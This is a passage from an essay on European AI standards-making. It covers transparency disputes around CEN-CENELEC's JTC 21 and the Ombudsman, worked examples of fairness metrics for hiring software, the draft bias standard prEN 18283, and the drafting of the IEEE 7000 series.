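CEN and CENELEC restrict who may see the drafts and what members can say about the work. Under a code of conduct presented at the start of each meeting, experts who use information from the discussion should not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, but they may keep using their own text if this does not harm the common work.

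These rules are a minor inconvenience for a company engineer, because colleagues with the same interests often sit on the committee too. They are a greater burden on a campaign group's only representative, who may not send the draft to a discrimination lawyer at another organisation for a second opinion or tell the press which company opposed a clause. An outside researcher who wants to trace a comment into the text, as described earlier, needs help from someone inside.

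Before the dispute reached the Ombudsman, the European Commission (2025) defended the restrictions in an answer to the Observatory, citing data protection and copyright as reasons not to share the member list and the minutes with the general public. It added that anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part. That is a real option for an organisation with the time to join, but it does not help a journalist or a member of the public who only wants to know who is writing the rules.

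On 16 July 2025 the Observatory complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It relied on the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling of 2024 and on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The Observatory reasoned that if the finished text is law, the public should also be able to see how it was developed.

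The Commission answered that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because companies that sell AI systems could not do so and the committee would lose their expertise.

The second answer is a good objection to copying the expert-group rules in full, but not to the Observatory's specific requests. A company engineer can disclose her employer, a consultant can name his clients, and both can stay on the committee. The stronger objection to disclosure is that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules and business model, which the Commission cannot simply rewrite.

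The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the first answer either. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out which legal instruments the Commission could use to demand more openness.

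The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. She did so because, according to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome as a request for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

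The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not broken its duties, but she endorsed the Observatory's concern about secrecy. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. Until those two bodies change their rules, members of JTC 21 remain under the same restrictions.

### The rights agency and the proposed regulation

In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC gained a new source of legal knowledge through an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises EU institutions and member states. The agency has permanent staff, so it can follow a long project without seeking new grants every few years, and engineers may find its reading of the law harder to dismiss than a campaigner's. The agreement does not change who votes, and its value to a working group will depend on whether the agency sends people to drafting meetings or only comments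 on finished drafts.

The Commission's proposal for a new standardisation regulation, published in October 2026, would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure effective participation by small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities, and add requirements on transparency and accountability, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The duty on national bodies could matter most, since they hold the votes. Under the present AI request, CEN and CENELEC must already report every six months on how they have helped stakeholders to take part. A body can meet this requirement by describing meetings and newsletters, so a stronger duty will need a way to measure "effective" participation.

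The same proposal is meant to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Shorter projects would cost a campaign group less, but would leave less time to find an expert, learn the procedure and win over national bodies. ANEC warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness. The proposal would also let other organisations contribute technical work in urgent or highly specialised cases, and it keeps common specifications, which are rules that the Commission adopts itself, as a fallback. A seat at CEN might give a group little influence if the decisive text were written elsewhere.

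EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports that SBS and two allied business federations, which represent small companies, say the proposal seems to limit their role to standards that support EU legislation. They also fear that free public access to standards will reduce the money available to support their experts. They say the proposal broadly keeps the current framework for including stakeholders, which suggests that the consumer, worker and environmental organisations would remain without a vote. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) repeated the call for stronger representation of small companies. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which supports open technology, says in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) that open source organisations would benefit significantly.

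The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on the text. Organisations that want a vote, or guaranteed funding for experts outside the four recognised bodies, can press both institutions for these changes.

### Choices for whoever fills the seat

Whoever seats an expert can decide some of these matters, most directly funding, without waiting for a new law. A grant that pays only for travel and meeting days leaves out the reading and drafting between meetings, when an expert prepares wording that the group can adopt. Fully funding an expert's work in one group for the life of a project is better than sending someone to five groups for a year.

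Voting rights are harder to change. Someone seating an expert at JTC 21 can give her more influence over the vote by also placing her on the national committee that instructs the delegates. An organisation that writes its own procedure can go further and give rights experts a share of the votes, or require written reasons and a second discussion whenever the group rejects their proposal. A full veto would let any disagreement halt the work and would probably discourage companies from joining.

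When offering a leadership post, the organiser should choose a group that drafts binding clauses. A project leader or editor prepares the text that everyone else amends. But a convenor who is expected to be neutral can't easily argue for her own organisation's position, so a second member from that organisation should do it.

That is one reason to seat several people. Another is that working groups meet at the same time and projects run longer than people stay in their jobs, so a single expert's illness or resignation can leave a field uncovered. A lawyer and an engineer working together can also turn an objection into a technical clause before the meeting. If there is money for only two people, putting both in the group that writes the most important standard will usually achieve more than putting each on a separate committee.

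Some warning signs appear in records that an organiser or evaluator can ask for.

| What to check | Sign that a seat is empty in practice |
|---|---|
| Date of joining | The expert arrived after the group had settled the scope and outline. |
| Written contributions | The minutes show attendance, but the expert has proposed no wording. |
| Place in the committee | The expert sits only in an advisory or inclusiveness group. |
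| Access to advice | The expert may not show a draft clause to anyone able to check it. |
| National support | No national body has taken up the expert's comments before a vote. |
| Budget | The money runs out before the public enquiry. |

A single sign is not conclusive. ECOS, for example, appears to the Commission to be monitoring the AI standards without joining the technical discussions. That may be a sensible use of staff for an environmental organisation with hundreds of other standards to follow. It becomes a problem only if CEN and CENELEC count ECOS as evidence that environmental interests helped write the text.

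## Turning a legal right into a requirement that can be tested

An expert who has a seat on a standards committee and enough time to take part still has to write a clause that someone can test, and legal rights aren't written that way.

### What a court decides and what a standard needs

In a discrimination case, the court judges something that has already happened. When a rejected job applicant complains, the judge decides whether the employer's practice limited her right and, if so, whether the employer can justify the limit. The usual test is proportionality, which requires the practice to serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for it, and not burden the applicant too heavily. The judgment covers one employer, one job and the evidence before the court, so another employer could use the same software for a different job and win.

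People who draft a standard have to set its requirements in advance, for products and companies they will never see. A testable requirement therefore needs an object, a measure, a method and a pass mark. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), a set of training slides for the officers who support European committees, gives a model requirement that a slicing machine's emission sound pressure level may not exceed 70 dB(A). The object is the machine, the measure is sound pressure, the method is a noise test, and the pass mark is 70 dB(A). Two competent assessors who run the test will get nearly the same reading.

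For software that ranks job applicants, drafters can disagree about all four, starting with the object. An employer may buy one product that reads CVs and another that ranks them, then choose its own cut-off. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes such a chain, in which every component looks compliant but the combined system discriminates. This can happen because differences in pass rates multiply across stages. If two stages each pass group B at 85% of the rate for group A, the whole chain passes group B at about 72% of group A's rate (0.85 × 0.85). A standard that covers only the ranking software will miss part of that difference.

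### The checklist for harmonised standards

The Commission judges drafts by the checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A draft's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible and verify compliance objectively, and its requirements must apply to the product, not to the company's competence. A harmonised standard must also fit EU law without interpreting the legal requirements or repeating them inappropriately. Its Annex Z must show which clause supports which legal requirement.

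Engineers find this hard too. According to the CEN-CENELEC slides, assessors found drafts non-compliant between January 2024 and November 2025 mainly because Annex Z matched clauses to the law badly or too vaguely, tests were not reproducible, or the text left room for arbitrary choices. Those drafts covered all kinds of products, so when a lawyer's clause fails on these grounds, it doesn't necessarily mean that the group is hostile to rights. CEN-CENELEC's guidance for drafters, *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, also bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. Legislators often use such phrases, as in the AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy.

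The clauses below are invented attempts to protect job applicants. Each one fails the checklist at a different point or for a different reason.

| Invented clause | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The software shall not discriminate on grounds of sex. | It repeats the law and gives no test. |
| The software shall not cause unjustified differences in rejection rates. | Two assessors can disagree about "unjustified". |
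| The rejection rates of women and men shall differ by no more than two percentage points. | It interprets the law, because it treats a two-point difference as acceptable. |
| The provider shall employ a discrimination lawyer. | It concerns the company's competence, not the product. |
| The software shall store only necessary personal data. | The provider decides what is "necessary". |
| The software shall delete each CV after six months. | It interprets the law, because six months can be too long for one purpose and too short for another. |

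The criteria conflict because drafters interpret the law if they put a number in the clause, but if they leave it out, the provider makes a choice that counts as arbitrary under the checklist. The noise limit for the slicing machine avoids this conflict because whether the machine passes doesn't depend on why it is loud.

Privacy is somewhat easier to test than non-discrimination, because much of it overlaps with security. An assessor can check whether software encrypts CVs, restricts access to them and deletes them on time. These checks cannot show whether the employer needed a photograph of the applicant. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form for assessing the use of personal data, has separate headings for the purpose, data minimisation, storage, necessity and proportionality, and the opinion of the people concerned. Storage limits are easy to express as properties of a product, but necessity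 and proportionality depend on the employer's purpose.

Measuring a property is often easier than deciding what result is acceptable. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published 18 metrics for the quality of data in AI systems. Tests on real datasets found both privacy risks and gender bias, according to Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*. A metric can detect a gender gap in a dataset, but a lawyer still has to say whether using the data would be unlawful.

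The rule that requirements must concern the product has exceptions. In October 2026 the Commission cited its first standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider runs its organisation. Article 17 of the Act imposes duties on the organisation, so a process requirement under that article supports the law directly. A rights expert who wants a process requirement should tie it to an article that already regulates the provider's conduct.

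### One screening tool and four measures of fairness

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. In group A 60 are qualified, and in group B 30 are. A screening tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
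| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
| Selected in total | 52 | 31 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 92% | 77% |

In computer science, "equal opportunity" means selecting the same share of qualified applicants from each group, and "predictive equality" means selecting the same share of unqualified applicants from each group. The tool satisfies both. It fails "demographic parity", which requires equal selection rates, because it selects 52% of group A and 31% of group B. It also fails "predictive parity", which requires that selected applicants be equally likely to be qualified in either group.

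Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators have used, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact, which the employer may then have to justify. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) compares this rule with the EU's non-discrimination directives, which mandate equal treatment. Here the ratio is 31 to 52, or 0.60, so the tool falls well below the 80% threshold even though its error rates are equal.

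To reach 0.8, the employer would have to select 42 people from group B, 11 more than before. The tool had rejected only six qualified people in that group, so at least five of the 11 would be unqualified. In the best case, 30 of the 42 (71%) would be qualified, and the tool would pass 17% of the unqualified people in group B, compared with 10% in group A. If the employer picked the 11 at random from the rejected applicants, only about one would be qualified, and the qualified share of the 42 would fall to 60%. The employer could instead select 38 people from group A rather than 52, but would have to reject at least ten qualified people whom the tool had selected.

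A better tool, one that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else, would take 60 from group A and 30 from group B, which would worsen the ratio to 0.50.

Algebra shows why the measures conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of its qualified members the tool selects, and *f* the share of its unqualified members the tool selects. The selection rate is then *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*), which gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52 for group A and 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.31 for group B. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates are equal only when *t* equals *f*, which means the tool selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones.

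The odds that a selected applicant is qualified are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *t*/*f*, which gives 12 to 1 in group A and about 3.4 to 1 in group B. When the groups have equal error rates but different values of *p*, the odds can match only if the tool never selects an unqualified person. An employer could achieve equal selection rates and equal odds, but not equal opportunity as well. For example, if it selected 30 people from each group and 27 of each 30 were qualified, it would select 45% of the qualified people in group A and 90% of those in group B.

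Conflict between measures of fairness has caused at least one well-known dispute. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes the case of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether offenders would commit further crimes. COMPAS penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness but was fair by another.

The calculation also depends on who decided that 60 people in group A and only 30 in group B were qualified. Suppose that managers had wrongly marked 20 capable people in group B as unqualified, and that the tool selected two of them. Group B then had 50 qualified applicants, and the tool selected 26 of them, or 52%, against 80% in group A. An assessor who relied on the managers' marks would still report equal error rates. So a clause on error rates needs a rule on how to establish who is qualified, and an employment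 lawyer or trade unionist may know more about that than the engineers do.

The requirement also needs a minimum number of applicants, because one decision can change the ratio substantially in a small group. If an employer selects five of ten people from group A and four of ten from group B, the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.8. With one fewer selected from group B, it drops to 0.6.

### Why EU law sets no fixed ratio

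In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot justify it. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) finds that the discrimination issues that automated decisions raise are mostly of this kind. It adds that neither the AI Act nor the 2026 regulation amending it specifies how to measure bias. The obligations for systems such as recruitment software apply from 2 December 2027, so providers have about a year to find out how to measure it.

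No single ratio would work because the legal test has two parts. A hospital that accepts only licensed nurses could justify a ratio of 0.60, because the licence protects patients and no milder rule would do so. A warehouse that got the same ratio by requiring perfect grammar probably could not. A ratio of 0.85 may still be unlawful if the criterion has nothing to do with the job. A limit of 0.8 would therefore fail the hospital and pass some employers who discriminate.

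In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered how large a gap between men and women had to be to count as evidence of discrimination. The case concerned a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought that these figures did not on their face show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, but said that a smaller gap could also count if it lasted for a long time. The House of Lords, which had referred the case, then decided by a majority that the lasting gap was enough, but accepted the British government's justification. The rule would have passed a four-fifths test, because 0.89 is above 0.8, so the government would not have had to justify it.

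A good result on a fairness metric does not settle the legal question, because courts decide case by case. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) notes that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it passes such a metric, and may also accept a disadvantage that has an objective justification. It still recommends using metrics to find risks. A company can then gather evidence for its justification before anyone complains.

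The word "fairness" gives drafters little help. According to Legal Theory Blog's summary of their paper, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), Davis and Schwemer note that the word's legal meaning is unclear and examine its use in four EU laws that govern AI, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A rights expert who sees the word in a draft should ask whether the group means one of the four measures above or the legal ban on discrimination.

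### Risk to the organisation and risk to the people affected

"Risk" causes a similar problem, because engineers and lawyers often use the word differently. In international management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or rights.

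In an invented case, a company's screening tool wrongly rejects 40 qualified disabled applicants a year. The company estimates a 2% annual chance of a lawsuit costing €200,000, so it expects to lose €4,000 a year. Repairing the tool would cost €30,000. Measured against the company's objectives, the risk is small and accepting it is rational, even though the tool is almost certain to harm 40 applicants a year.

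These two meanings were one reason the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management. The Commission also found that the two management systems have different aims. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 are expected to consider their systems' effects on individuals and society, but they are managing their own objectives, whereas the AI Act requires a system for complying with the law.

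The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, adopts the Act's approach. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, its scope covers risks to people's health, safety and rights and excludes the management of risks that organisations face. The provider has to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft specifies no levels. Our company could no longer count only its own €4,000, but it could still write a criterion that accepts the 40 rejections, unless an assessor or regulator objected.

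### Why some rights assessments refuse to average

Many companies score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, both on a scale of one to five, and then add or average the scores. This is quick and lets managers compare very different problems, but it can hide a serious violation of rights. Suppose an assessor rates a system's effect on four rights from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), and gives non-discrimination a 4 and privacy, free expression and education a 1 each. The average is 1.75, which looks mild. If the assessor adds a fifth right that the system barely affects, also rated 1, the average falls to 1.6, even though the discrimination is just as severe.

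A note on assessing rights in EU-funded research avoids this problem. Mantelero (2026), a law professor who advised the Commission's research department, presents it in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*. The assessor rates each right separately on four levels of likelihood and four of severity, without numeric scores or averages across rights, according to Rijo (2026) in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The note is advice for researchers, not official EU guidance.

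Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Developers can therefore build software around separate ratings, and a standard could also require them.

Rating each right separately fits the law better than averaging the ratings. A court would not excuse discrimination because the same system protected privacy well. Judges do weigh when they assess proportionality, but they weigh a limit on a right against the aim it serves, and they give reasons that others can challenge.

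Two assessors using such scales can disagree on whether an effect is "high" or "very high", so a rating is not a testable requirement. Companies also usually rate themselves. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 privacy risks as low in a GDPR assessment and was still fined for breaching the article that requires such assessments. A binding clause can reduce the disagreement by describing each level with examples and requiring the assessor to record who took part and what evidence they used.

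From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI will have to assess its effects on rights before they start using it, and send the results to a supervisory authority. They will have to use a questionnaire from the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office has prepared a draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and anyone can comment on it until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Commenting on the draft could be a better use of a small campaign group's time than spending years on a committee, because every organisation that has to do the assessment must fill in the questionnaire.

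### Four ways to write the clause

Drafters who cannot copy the law can set one limit for everyone, require each provider to choose and justify its own limit, write separate rules for each use, or leave the law to determine what is acceptable.

| Approach | Invented clause | What an assessor can check | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a threshold | The ratio of selection rates shall be at least 0.8. | The result | The drafters |
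| Fix a procedure | The provider shall choose a measure and a limit before testing, and shall give reasons for both. | The date, the reasons and the result | The provider |
| Write for one use | A tool that screens licensed nurses shall select at least 90% of the qualified applicants in each group. | The result in that use | The drafters, for one occupation |
| Leave it to the law | The provider shall report selection and error rates for each group. | Whether the report is complete and correct | Regulators and courts |

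A fixed threshold is the easiest requirement to test but the hardest to defend. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for giving no specific metrics, warns that systems may therefore perpetuate existing biases, and sketches a framework for quantified fairness. The warning is justified, because a provider without a limit can call almost any result acceptable. But the perfect tool in the example above would fail to meet a limit of 0.8, and an employer could meet it by selecting at random.

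Drafters writing a standard for a single use can settle facts that vary too much across uses. For nurses, they can define "qualified" partly by the licence, and an expert from a nurses' union can tell them which other criteria matter. They can also put a number in such a clause without it having to be right for bank loans or school places. The obstacle is the amount of work, because every use would need its own drafting project and the few rights experts on JTC 21 are already spread across several working groups. Each standard would also need updating as occupations change.

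Several documents leave it to the law or to the reader to decide what is fair. A Danish Standards specification on bias helps readers decide which biases are unwanted but gives no guidance on fairness. The international report on bias that CEN-CENELEC adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) covers equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, but as a technical report it cannot oblige anyone to use them. Such texts give lawyers and engineers a common vocabulary, but a provider can follow them without changing its product.

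If standards bodies do not set limits, someone else may have to. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the AI Act in effect hands political decisions to bodies that should make only technical ones. It proposes a benchmarking institute to take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. The Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications where standards do not adequately address fundamental rights concerns. Officials who set limits this way would at least answer to elected politicians, though the Commission has so far preferred to wait for the standards.

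### The draft European standard on bias

JTC 21 based prEN 18283, its draft standard on bias, on a procedure. The draft supports the AI Act's article on data. IEEE 7003, the IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias, also centres on procedure. The European draft went out for public comment in October 2026, and *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its main requirements.

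A provider must first identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin and disability. It must choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile", which is part of the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

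For the screening tool above, the provider might decide that the main risk is rejecting qualified people from group B. It could then choose equal opportunity as its metric and allow a difference of ten percentage points between the groups. Under the draft, the provider bears the burden of showing that the system is acceptable, which matters a great deal when there is little data.

One common way to show that a tool meets the tolerance is to calculate a margin of error and check that the whole range lies within the tolerance. With 60 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B, the measured difference is zero, but the margin at the usual 5% level is almost 15 points in each direction. The tool fails because the true difference could easily be more than ten points. Even with a measured difference of zero, the provider would need about 220 applicants from each group to pass. A conventional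 significance test would have found no significant difference and cleared the tool on the original 200 applicants, since small samples make differences hard to detect.

The tolerance is the weak point. If the provider had allowed 15 points instead of 10, the same tool would have passed on the same data. Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a company from picking 15 after it has seen the results, but the company can still choose 15 at the start. The test therefore depends on how strictly assessors examine the company's reasons for its choice.

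The draft may also fall short of the Commission's checklist. Under CEN-CENELEC's guidance, a text is contrary to EU law if it lets its users decide on the specification, and prEN 18283 lets the provider choose both the metric and the tolerance. JTC 21 can answer that an assessor can verify the date of the profile, repeat the calculations and compare the result with the tolerance. But two assessors may still disagree on whether the provider's reasons are good enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which proposes its own data bias profiles, treats as an open question what evidence would show sufficient effort against bias.

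The scope of the draft also needs attention. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The phrase "in the context of the AI Act" follows, and the list of groups comes from the Charter, so the standard does not leave companies entirely free to decide what counts as discrimination. But the law may forbid a bias that a company has not specified as unwanted. A lawyer could propose a one-line addition, "or prohibited by Union or national non-discrimination law".

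Providers must test the data and the system's outputs, but according to Napolitano the draft only recommends checking what happens to people once the system is in use. Job applicants may need that "should" to be a "shall", because an employer's recruiters can act on the tool's recommendations differently for women and men. Providers could object that they don't control what their customers do, but they could give employers a method for checking their results, and a clause could require this.

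The bias profile goes to the authorities but not to the public. Napolitano considers this a serious gap, and evidence from Facebook's job advertisements supports her view. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the employers had not targeted either sex. Global Witness, a campaign group, discovered the pattern, and equality bodies in the Netherlands and France then found discrimination. Job applicants cannot see whom a screening tool rejects, so campaigners would have to carry out similar investigations.

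European trade unions sent in proposals on an earlier working draft, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The unions describe them as added guidance on reducing bias. If they remain guidance, they will bind nobody. The comments that would do most for applicants are those that limit the provider's choice, for example:

- a minimum number of people from each group in the test
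- an upper limit on the tolerance, or a duty to obtain outside advice above a certain level
- a duty to report all four fairness measures, including those that the provider did not choose
- a list of reasons that cannot justify a metric, such as the fact that the system scores best on it

The first three would still give an assessor a number or a record to check, and the list of excluded reasons at least limits what can be argued.

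### Should a standard set the limit at all?

Gornet and Maxwell think a standard may define measures of fairness and explain how to calculate them, but should not say which measure to use in a given case, what level of unfairness is acceptable, or how much accuracy to give up for fairness. They argue that a threshold for unfairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and that only regulators and judges can rule on that. They also object on technical grounds that an AI system's results depend heavily on its data and on the situation, so a limit that works in one place may mean little in another.

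The choice of formula can also hide a choice about how well a system must work for each group of people. The US standards agency NIST compared measures for facial recognition that summarise error rates across groups. A measure that compares the best-served group with the worst-served one can change greatly after a small change in the settings. A measure based on averages is steadier, but it can give the same score to a system that works reasonably well for everybody and one that works very badly for one group and very well for the rest.

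Companies could then publish whichever measure makes them look best, with the authority of a standard. Consumers might also take the CE mark, which a provider puts on a product to declare that it meets EU rules, as proof that a system respects their rights. Gornet and Maxwell point to breast implants that carried the mark and had serious defects. They prefer standards that require disclosure, and cite a similar proposal by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt to give regulators, judges and users standard information by default.

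The weakness of this position is that when the standard leaves the decision out, the provider makes it instead. A provider that sells a screening tool has to set a cut-off, which means accepting some difference between groups. Most providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance with the AI Act, so no outsider has to review that choice before the tool goes on sale. Judges can correct it later, but only if a rejected applicant suspects discrimination and can afford to sue.

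Gornet and Maxwell fear that a standard could permit some level of discrimination, but the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act requirements that a standard supports. It does not cover the EU's equality directives, so an applicant could still bring a discrimination claim against an employer whose software fully met prEN 18283. In practice, though, a judge with no statistical training may be reluctant to rule against a company that followed an official European method.

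A threshold can also trigger a review instead of setting a limit. A clause could require the provider to look for the cause, consider less harmful alternatives and record its conclusions if the ratio of selection rates falls below 0.8. The hospital with licensed nurses would fall below the threshold and then have to justify its ratio, much as it would in court. Providers with a ratio of 0.81 might stop looking for problems. Drafters can reduce that risk by leaving the clause out of Annex Z. A company would still have to follow the clause to claim conformity with the standard, but would gain no legal presumption from it.

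In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. They found that judges rely on context, and often on intuition, to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap must be to count, so software cannot apply the legal test by itself. They propose that companies routinely report one statistic, "conditional demographic disparity", as a common starting point for evidence, with courts still making the decision.

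The statistic compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones, first overall and then among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the screening example, group B makes up 59% of the rejected and 37% of the selected, a disparity of 22 points. Among qualified applicants, group B makes up a third of both the rejected and the selected, and among unqualified applicants it makes up 64% of both, so accounting for qualification reduces the disparity to zero.

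Critics can object that the result depends entirely on the condition. If managers had undervalued people in group B, as in the earlier variation, the figures would show no discrimination after conditioning on the managers' judgment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reasonably answer that the court must decide whether a condition is legitimate, and can do so only if it knows which one the company used. A company that reported only the zero would withhold that information.

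This proposal would fit easily into the bias profile of prEN 18283. A binding clause could require the provider to report the disparity before and after applying each condition, and to give the reason for it. Two assessors could repeat the calculation and get the same figures, and a judge or regulator could then decide whether the reason is good enough.

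## Ethicists as authors: the IEEE 7000 series

People who work on ethics helped choose the subjects of the IEEE 7000 series, a family of standards on ethical problems in technology, and wrote much of the text. Rights experts on JTC 21, by contrast, mostly amend drafts that others have planned.

The series grew out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a programme that began in 2016 and is best known for *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long document of principles. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018) explained in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* that the aim was to turn those principles into practical standards that companies could use. Eleven projects were then under way, and IEEE later raised the number to fifteen. IEEE had authorised the first, IEEE 7000 on system design, about six months before the programme published the first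 version of its principles. The working group therefore had no finished list to turn into clauses, and it later decided not to start from such lists at all.

### Who wrote IEEE 7000

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna who writes on digital ethics, helped start the project and was vice-chair of its working group. In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022), she recalls that the group started from her textbook on ethical innovation. The members set out their expectations in two surveys, and she wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, the control of data, the treatment of risk and the ethical foundations. The group spent the next two years revising the draft and answered more than a thousand comments.

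By her count, 154 experts took part at some point, 34 of them as working group members, although the published standard lists 43 members including officers. They were volunteers from fields including engineering, philosophy, theology and consulting.

In the final ballot, 93% of the 77 voters approved the text. The lists of names in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, show that 18 of those voters had also sat on the working group. Even if all 18 voted yes and nobody abstained, approval among the 59 who had not would have been about 91%, far above the 75% that IEEE requires. Those 59 had less reason to resist than companies have on JTC 21, though, because no law relied on the standard and companies could ignore it.

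An expert who writes the first draft plainly has influence, and here the result can be compared with an earlier standard. The group modelled its processes on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a general standard for developing systems, and an annex to IEEE 7000 shows how the two correspond. The general standard has no special focus on ethical values, and the questions from moral philosophy, the criteria for ranking values and the "ethical value requirements" are all additions. Engineers supplied most of the form, such as the division into activities, inputs and outputs. It is still hard to say what IEEE would have written without Spiekermann and her colleagues, because it might never have started the project.

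Early on, the group also chose not to concentrate on better AI, algorithmic accountability or ethical algorithms, because Spiekermann and her colleagues thought that focus would shrink the standard's mission. The published scope accordingly excludes specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, which limits what the standard can do. The vice-chair describes this as the group's own wish, whereas an observer might suspect company lobbying if JTC 21 had dropped such guidance.

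### What philosophers and engineers had to explain to each other

Members of the 7000 group struggled to put moral philosophy into words that engineers could use. They wondered whether engineers could be expected to know what a "virtue" or a "personal maxim" (a rule people set for themselves) was. They also debated what values are and whether anyone can measure them. The engineering side asked how a careful study of values could fit into agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and adjust their plans. The group also had to connect the people who plan products with the people who build them, so that ethical requirements would be on the same list of work as ordinary features.

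Part of the solution was to turn each moral theory into a question that a project team could ask the people affected. Some of the philosophers' vocabulary remains in the published criteria for ranking values, which refer to leaders' "personal maxims".

IEEE 7014 covers "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect people's emotions or states of mind and respond to them. In *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (Technology and Society, 2021), members of the standard's working group report that some of them believed in universal ethical answers, while others thought ethics depended on local and social circumstances. Better wording could not solve this disagreement, and they had not reconciled the two views. They did write a shared dictionary of technical terms, and they say the non-engineers came to understand the practical side of the technology better while the engineers learned how varied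 ethical thinking is.

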